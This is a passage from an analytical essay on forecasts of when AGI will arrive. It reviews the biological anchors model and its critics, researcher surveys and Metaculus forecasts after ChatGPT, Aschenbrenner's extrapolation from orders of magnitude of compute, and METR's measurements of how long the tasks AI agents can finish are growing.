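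The record of earlier forecasts also supported Yudkowsky. Since Moravec, such estimates had tended to put AGI about thirty years ahead. In Alexander's paraphrase of the essay in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Yudkowsky predicts that somebody will publish another thirty-year estimate when the end of the world is two years away. He expected AGI earlier than Cotra did. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first.

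The same paraphrase includes a reply on Cotra's behalf. She had checked what her method would have predicted in earlier years, and it would also have given a date around 2050. The predicted date would therefore have stayed about the same as time passed, rather than always being thirty years away. This answers the historical argument fairly well, but not the argument about algorithms.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, gave a better answer to that objection. He agreed with most of the weaknesses critics had found, but valued the report for the limits it sets. If nature produced intelligence with a certain amount of computing, then developers who can afford that much and can search more cleverly than nature did should probably be able to produce it too. They may need far less, in which case AGI would come sooner. Setting this upper limit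 doesn't require knowing the algorithm in advance.

This upper limit is less certain than it sounds. On Cotra's assumptions, the largest training run in 2100 would use about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, so repeating evolution's 10^41 would require algorithms tens of thousands of times more efficient. It would also require a substitute for the training environment, since evolution took place across a whole planet, and computing power alone would not provide one.

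Yudkowsky was right that the anchors could not support a particular date and, if current forecasts are roughly correct, that AGI would arrive before the 2050s. His expectation of a new kind of method has been less accurate so far. As Astral Codex Ten notes, progress since 2020 has come mostly from the approach Cotra described, with more computing and steadily better algorithms. The failure of her date is weak evidence against the anchors themselves, because the growth rates alone explain it.

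### Kokotajlo's shorter timeline from the same model

Daniel Kokotajlo also thought Cotra's date was much too late, but he liked her method. In a review of the *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared it to a climate model, and other forecasts to merely extending a temperature chart or polling people with vaguely related credentials. He thought everyone should derive a timeline from some version of it. For instance, someone who believes that data is scarcer than computing can raise the requirement and put in a trend for data.

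Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra about the inputs to her forecast. He thought a transformative model would need much less computing power than she estimated, and he worried that the requirement would also fall faster. He also wanted to forecast an earlier event, the point at which people lose the ability to change how AI turns out.

In a 2021 essay, he defended the lower requirement by asking what researchers could build with 2020's methods and a trillion times more computing than the largest training runs of the day, about 3 × 10^35 FLOP. His examples included training a vastly larger GPT, teaching one system to play every available game, and simulating evolution. He thought it very likely that at least one such project would succeed, whereas Cotra's distribution gave roughly even odds that this much computing would be enough. His argument relies on imagination, as does any estimate of a horizon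 length, but it has the advantage of starting from systems that already existed.

The two rates of growth from the earlier table show what each anchor would imply if growth had been constant since 2020.

| Anchor | Date at 2.5-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2032 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2048 | 2031 |
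| Neural network, long horizon | 2055 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

Kokotajlo was right about the faster trend, which accounts for most of the shift to earlier dates. At 10.7-fold growth, even the medium-horizon anchor gives 2031, so a forecaster no longer needs to assume a low computing requirement to expect transformative AI soon. The choice of anchor also matters less, because all six dates fall within 13 years instead of 33. The later dates assume that growth can continue at this pace well into the 2030s, which many forecasters doubt.

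The evidence on how much computing transformative AI requires is mixed. Effective compute has already passed the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP without producing transformative AI, so the lowest estimates were wrong. But Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. If that is correct, AI began to speed up its own development with much less computing than the middle of Cotra's distribution, as Kokotajlo expected.

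Forecasters can now also measure how close AI is to doing the work of AI researchers, which Cotra could not do in 2020. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still forecast from the growth of effective compute. But they now estimate the compute needed to automate coding from the length of software tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, instead of from comparisons with the brain.

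## Forecasts after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

AI researchers made their sharpest recorded forecast revision between two surveys about fourteen months apart. In the summer of 2022, they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, only a year earlier than researchers had said in 2016. In October 2023, they gave it the same chance by 2047.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

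In the year before the 2023 survey, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Google and Anthropic released competitors, and two widely publicized open letters warned about the risks of AI. Grace and colleagues sent the 2023 survey to researchers who had published in six venues, up from two in 2022. They received 2,778 replies, nearly four times as many as the year before.

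| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier, but between 2016 and 2022 it had moved 28 years later, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed. The FAOL forecast deserves less weight because it swings this much and because fewer people gave one (774, against 1,714 for HLMI).

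Chance is an unlikely explanation for either drop. Among people who gave years, Grace and colleagues found that differences this large would be rare if opinion had not changed (*p* = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for FAOL). The question format doesn't explain the HLMI drop either. The wait for a 50% chance fell by twelve years under both formats, from 29 to 17 among people who gave years and from 46 to 34 among those who gave probabilities.

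The new venues were a more serious worry. If authors at ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR expected AI sooner than authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the date would have moved even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups within the 2023 survey, where both had answered the same questions in the same three weeks, and found that their opinions were similar. If half the respondents had come from the old venues and still said 2060, the other half would have had to say something like the mid-2030s to produce the drop by themselves.

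This check rules out the venues as the main cause. It can't show that the same people changed their minds, because each survey went to people who had published in the previous year, and that group changes.

### A small move on tasks, a large one on everything

Forecasts for particular tasks moved earlier in the 2023 survey, as they should have if researchers had learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that AI was further along than they thought, but the change was small. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates in 2023 and 11 got later ones. The average date moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the average wait shortened by about two years, which is a fifth of the wait for a task ten years away. By comparison, the wait for HLMI fell by about a third.

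The 2016 survey had asked about 18 of these tasks, and researchers now gave later dates for 15 of them than they had then. They also gave later dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, three of the four occupations in the survey. The date for the fourth, "AI researcher", had moved earlier.

Part of this shift to later dates is an artifact of the survey's design. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already done it, and a respondent who didn't know that a task had been done could only name a future year. A task that people in 2016 expected by 2021 therefore had to move later. But this can't explain the later dates for surgeons and truck drivers, because nobody had fully automated those jobs.

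Researchers in 2023 expected many individual achievements later than researchers in 2016 had, but expected machines to outperform humans at every task (HLMI) fourteen years sooner. They can't have derived the HLMI date from their dates for individual tasks. They even expected one kind of task, solving famous open problems in mathematics, to take 27 years, three years longer than HLMI.

Respondents' views on how AI progresses were also fairly stable. The share who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Respondents were no more inclined than before to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that does research speeds up its own improvement. As in 2016, the median respondent gave the argument for one about an even chance of being broadly right, and gave a 10% chance that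 AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI.

Respondents also had not come to see computing power as the main cause of progress. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report how respondents thought progress over the past decade would have differed with only half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most, and less research effort or algorithmic progress the least, but their estimates for all five were fairly close. So many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

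The change seems to be in a general impression of how close machines are to people. That would fit the timing of ChatGPT, which millions of people could question about anything they liked, whereas they had mostly encountered earlier language models as benchmark scores. Updating on this impression has some justification, because a system that is passable at thousands of tasks provides evidence about generality that no single task can. But the new date still rests on judgment as much as the old one did.

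One calculation in the survey gives the earlier date some support. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Someone who has worked on translation for five years and thinks the field has covered a fifth of the distance should expect the rest to take twenty years at the same pace. The median time remaining, calculated this way, was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, so the comparison makes the HLMI date look somewhat better supported than it is.

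The researchers asked about FAOL most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which are similar to their own, as among the last that would be automated. They named these more often than jobs in science, medicine, management or the arts, even though chatbots began to write usable code that year.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that forecasts kept moving earlier, but it doesn't show whether the 2024 drop was close to the size of the one in 2023.

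### What moved the forecasters on Metaculus

Surveys a year apart can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4 or earlier models, but the forecasting site Metaculus keeps a continuous record of forecasts. In 2020 it opened two questions, known as the "weak" and "strong" AGI questions, on when someone would announce a general AI system. Each requires a single system to pass four tests.

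| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
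| Learning or acting | Explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

The median forecast on the weak question fell most before ChatGPT's release. It was in the early 2040s at the start of 2022. DeepMind published Chinchilla in March, and in April Google published PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, an image generator. In those weeks the median fell to the mid-2030s. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. The median then fell to about 2028. The median on the strong question fell more slowly, from the 2050s to around 2040 during 2022, and then to the early 2030s in the months around GPT-4's release.

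Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the predicted time until AGI had fallen from fifty years to five, even on forecasting questions that include robotics.

The 2022 survey of researchers opened in June, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato had been announced, and its respondents still said 2060. The same models had already shortened the weak AGI forecast by more than a decade. Researchers had the technical evidence, so their survey answers probably changed later because of the widespread use of ChatGPT, and perhaps the public alarm that followed.

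The Metaculus forecasts don't show that the forecasters simply read the evidence better. A system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever test is passed last. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was within four points of one requirement for strong AGI, but it was not progress on assembling the model car. Forecasters who expected the car to be the last obstacle had little reason to change their dates when GPT-4 came out, unless they also took progress in language as a sign that robots would soon improve. Some presumably did, and Gato was a reason to. Others may have forecast when AGI would arrive in some looser sense and paid little attention to the exact criteria. The published median doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether existing forecasters changed their minds or new ones joined because AI was in the news.

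### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

A few prominent researchers gave the kind of reasons that surveys and medians leave out. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In a post two days later he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

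Hinton had spent decades trying to make neural networks work more like brains, on the assumption that this would make them better. In interviews that spring, he said he had come to suspect that the networks' way of learning was better than the brain's. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person. Its learning algorithm might therefore be better at packing knowledge into connections. A thousand copies of a digital model can also each learn from different data and then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their parameters, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words. He was also impressed that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as an informal test of understanding.

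The argument from sharing is strong, and it doesn't depend on how good GPT-4 was. The argument from connections is weaker, because GPT-4 was trained on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person learns to drive, argue and cook from far less experience, so the brain may still have the better learning algorithm where data is scarce. Hinton replied that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 did, and that it should be compared with an adult, who also has years of prior learning. His reply is reasonable for tasks that resemble something in the training data. The main dispute was, and to some extent still is, how far it applies to other tasks.

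Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers used to place human-level AI decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. Bengio's own research had focused on slow, deliberate reasoning, the kind people use to work through an unfamiliar problem, which he believed neural networks lacked. ChatGPT had mastered language without it. If reasoning was the main thing still missing, and many well-funded groups were working on it, he could no longer be confident that adding it would take decades.

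Neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio offered a calculation for his revised forecast. Their revisions are still useful evidence because both knew the methods as well as anyone and had to admit that their earlier judgment was wrong. But expert intuition about AGI dates has a poor record, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and did not think they were close to human intelligence.

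### Four years, thirteen years and forty

People who had studied timelines for years disagreed just as much. In November 2023, the forum LessWrong published a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI. They first agreed to forecast when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, which removed most of the usual confusion over definitions. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

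All three accepted that scaling had worked and that companies would spend far more on it. They disagreed about what would happen when a model that was good at answering questions had to do a job. Kokotajlo thought models lacked only a few fairly obvious abilities, mainly acting on a computer for long periods and correcting their own mistakes, and that several rich companies were already training models to do this. He expected AI to automate AI research first and the remaining jobs soon after.

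Cotra found that path plausible but doubted that skill at short tasks would carry over so easily to long ones, where feedback is slow. This was the horizon-length problem from her 2020 report, which had dealt with it by multiplying FLOP estimates. By 2023, it was more a matter of watching whether the next models could finish longer pieces of work.

Erdil's case rested on obstacles that nobody had yet identified. Several times, machines had mastered a task that seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess, and researchers then discovered how much else intelligence involved. On this view, the list of remaining obstacles looked short in 2023 because people notice the next obstacle only after clearing the current one. He also thought that tests overstated how useful AI systems were, since companies would already be paying much more for AI that could do most of what the scores implied.

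Kokotajlo responds to arguments of this kind by asking what the obstacle is. That is a fair challenge, but Erdil doesn't need to name one, just as an engineer can expect a building to be delayed without knowing the cause. The weakness of his position is that it gives little guidance on when to abandon it, since each cleared obstacle can count either as progress toward AGI or as one more thing that turned out not to be enough. So agreeing in advance on what would be surprising was probably the most useful thing the three of them could do. A forecaster with a four-year median should become doubtful if agents still can't complete a day's work after two or three years, and one with a forty-year median should become doubtful if they can.

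Most researchers don't seem to have known how widely they disagreed. The 2023 survey asked them how much their view of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that became the best-known argument for AGI arriving in the 2020s. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said the forecast required only believing in straight lines on a graph.

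Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, because it could sometimes string together a few sensible sentences, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He then counted how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute separated the two models, and how many more orders of magnitude developers were likely to add in the next four years.

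| Factors of ten from | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | Next four years (2023 to 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess for the second period was about five. He reasoned that a jump as large as the last one should take models from the level of a high-school student to something like an expert. He also expected a further gain from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let people use abilities a model already has. Training GPT-4 to behave as a chatbot was one such change. The next would give models tools, long memories and time to think, and turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker". He expected such a system to be able to do the work of an AI researcher, and AI would then speed up its own development.

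Like others who based their forecasts on compute, he expected AGI either soon or much later. He thought developers would slow down after about 2030, because spending can't keep growing so fast and the easy gains from specialized chips happen only once.

He made the sound assumption that computing and algorithms would each add half an order of magnitude a year. Together they would increase effective compute tenfold annually, close to the 10.7-fold rate that led Cotra's model to 2030. But four years of tenfold growth is four orders of magnitude, so his best guess of five was already somewhat optimistic. Raw computing has since grown a little more slowly than he assumed, at least in the runs with published estimates. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest known run as of July 2026 used about 25 times as much, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude.

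The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is the conversion of orders of magnitude into school years. Nothing in the scaling laws implies that equal multiples of compute bring equal gains in ability. Under the Chinchilla formula, five orders of magnitude more compute would remove about 83% of the loss above the floor. The next five would remove 83% of what was left, or 14% of the original amount. The formula doesn't show how these reductions translate into ability. If ability follows the amount of loss removed, the second jump is about a sixth the size of the first. If it follows the proportion removed, the jumps are equal, as his argument requires. Most of the difficult reasoning may also lie in the last small part of the loss, in which case the second jump could be worth more than the first.

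The comparison with children hides this uncertainty, because a model's abilities don't develop together as a child's do. A high-school student who could pass a bar exam, as GPT-4 did, could also keep track of a week's homework, but GPT-4 could not. It did better than most adults on exams and worse than most teenagers at working alone for an afternoon, so no single school grade describes where it started or how far it had to go. Aschenbrenner relied on "unhobbling" to close that gap, and this was the only part of his argument for which he had no trend line.

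## Reasoning models and the length of tasks AI can finish, 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner had expected models to improve if they were given time to think. In September 2024, three months after his essay, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. His argument had lacked a trend line for how well models can work alone, and METR published one in March 2025. Many forecasters now start from that trend.

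### A second use for compute

GPT-4 began its answer at once and did about the same amount of computing for each token, however hard the question was. A reasoning model first writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, and can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Users could already get earlier models to write out some working by asking them to think step by step, but those models rarely recovered from a mistake.

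OpenAI trained o1 to reason better through reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out the ideal reasoning, but a computer must be able to check the answer, as in mathematics or in code that comes with tests.

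OpenAI found that o1 improved steadily with more compute, both during reinforcement learning and while answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, o1's score rose to 83%.

Reasoning models arrived as people were beginning to doubt that larger pretraining runs were worth the money. In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It solved 37% of the AIME problems, while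 o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%.

These scores show that developers could get a large gain in some skills without paying for a much bigger pretrained model. They don't show that the scaling laws had failed, since the laws always implied diminishing returns. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorization. GPT-4o had scored 5%. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method, so other developers could copy it.

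Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase that compute tenfold without building larger data centers. Once it takes up much of the total, it can grow only as fast as total compute does. Some of the rapid progress after 2024 may therefore have been a one-time gain from this increase.

### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that comes closer than contest scores to showing whether a model can finish a day's work. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

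The researchers collected 170 tasks from three sets. The shortest 66 were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research. A task of about an hour might be to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that applies them. One eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

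METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt.

On the two sets of longer tasks, 286 of the 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks is not obviously less reliable than the people METR hired, although some of those people may have failed because they gave up.

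Each model then attempted each task about eight times, with tools for running code. METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any other success rate, and the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86.

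Ord suggested a simpler explanation of the curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success would then halve with each additional 50% horizon of length, like the decay of a radioactive element. The two curves give these chances for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours:

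| Length of task for a person | Logistic curve (*β* = 0.86) | Constant chance of a fatal mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% | over 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% | 97% |
| 24 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 40 hours | 7% | about one in a million |

If the chance of a mistake were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider, so success seems to fall more gradually than that as tasks get longer. One reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

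The table also shows why a two-hour horizon is less impressive for work that needs near-perfect reliability. The logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute, but nobody can measure this well. METR (2026) estimates that doing so would take about 300 very different, almost error-free tasks of each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

A horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only twenty or thirty minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

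### From two seconds to a work week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. In March 2025 the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of just under an hour. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. In a later revision of the paper, which includes o3 at 110 minutes, the doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

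The doubling time is more certain than the horizon of any one model. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, its estimate of every model's horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would hardly change. The 80% horizon was much shorter and doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

Reasoning models seem to have sped up the growth in the length of tasks AI can finish. The o3 result was too far above the old trend to be likely by chance (*p* = 0.006). The researchers also read through failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1, and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked in 12 of its 31 attempts, while o1 did this in only two of 32. OpenAI's training was supposed to teach o1 to recover from mistakes, which matters more the longer a task is. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed attempts.

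METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but the recent trend was faster than previously estimated.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
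| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The models were the same, but switching to the new tasks cut the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The faster pace appears on both sets of tasks, but exactly how fast depends on which tasks METR happened to have.

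Some of the speed-up may also come from the scale used to measure time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

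That would have made progress look greater than it was between GPT-4, which could finish tasks of about three and a half minutes, and the models of late 2024. It can't explain later progress, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already finish tasks of more than thirty minutes.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
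| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon (the length of tasks AI can finish) doubled about 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months. Two noisy measurements aren't enough to establish the pace, but this one is closer to the trend since 2023 than to the earlier doubling time of seven months.

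### Running out of long tasks

The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the method was reaching its limit. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails, and few remained. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she did not take the twelve-hour figure literally. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the task set nearly saturated, a month after enlarging it.

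In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By August, several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still had no published horizon.

In November, METR enlarged the set again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The new tasks are therefore long enough to measure current models. At this pace, though, a set with tasks up to four times as long as the best model's horizon would be useful for only about seven months, and timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive.

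### How far to a work year?

To turn horizons into a timeline, a forecaster has to choose a starting point, a target and a doubling time. Suppose the starting point is an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and the target is a work year of 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow by a factor of about 645, which takes about 9.3 doublings. That would take about three years if the horizon doubles every four months, and about five and a half years if it doubles every seven months.

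| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 5.8 | spring 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | mid-2029 | autumn 2031 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | end of 2029 | autumn 2032 |

Raising the target from one work year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, which take six months at the faster pace and eleven at the slower one. Switching between the two paces moves the date for one-work-year tasks by more than two years. Accepting 50% reliability instead of 80% would make each date eight to eighteen months earlier, if the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as it was in 2025.

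All these dates assume a constant doubling time, which may be the weakest assumption. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the horizon would reach a work year in 25 months and become infinite in 40. An infinite horizon is conceivable, because an AI that could do anything a person can, given enough time, would not start to fail at any task length. The AI Futures Project's model allows for such acceleration. Growth could instead slow down if reinforcement learning runs short of compute or of problems with checkable answers.

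Kwa and colleagues projected when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one work month. They got mid-2029 from the trend since 2019, and 2027 or even late 2026 from the faster trend since 2024. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week is about two doublings short of a month. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a model would reach a month in mid-2027, so the faster trend has been more accurate so far. However, METR measured GPT-6 Astra on the enlarged task set, and adding tasks had already changed the trend once.

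Even if AI could finish tasks that take people a month, a year or three years, that would not settle whether AGI had arrived. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI that could outperform most experts who had a month to work on a task would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant any intellectual work, and METR's tasks are nearly all software.

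It's also unclear what a three-year task would be. METR's tasks are self-contained, so one person can do each of them alone, whereas almost every project that takes people months involves working with others. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task either, since a thousand people could do them at once. A long task requires someone to remember what they tried months earlier when something breaks. A horizon of a few weeks might be enough for AGI if most long projects are many short tasks plus some coordination, but even a long horizon on software might not be enough if those projects depend on judgment that takes years to acquire.

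### Clean tasks and messy jobs

METR's graph of its measurements became the most widely shared chart in the debate about timelines. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Much of the criticism is about whether results on METR's tasks can be extended to jobs.

All the original tasks had automatic scoring, which suits models trained on answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. This is good evidence that progress doesn't stall as soon as tasks get messier, although even the messiest tasks were less messy than most jobs.

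Passing the tests is also a low standard for code that other people have to maintain. In a later METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its work was good enough to use without changes.

Outside software, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If models' horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software but doubles just as often, that field is 6.6 doublings behind. The lag is a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, or almost four years if it takes seven. It would be much longer in fields where progress is slower because nobody can check answers quickly.

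METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness matters for forecasts in which AI soon takes over that research.

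AI companies have started to publish figures from their own work that are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run OpenAI's models. The research result suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, less than a tenth of a work week.

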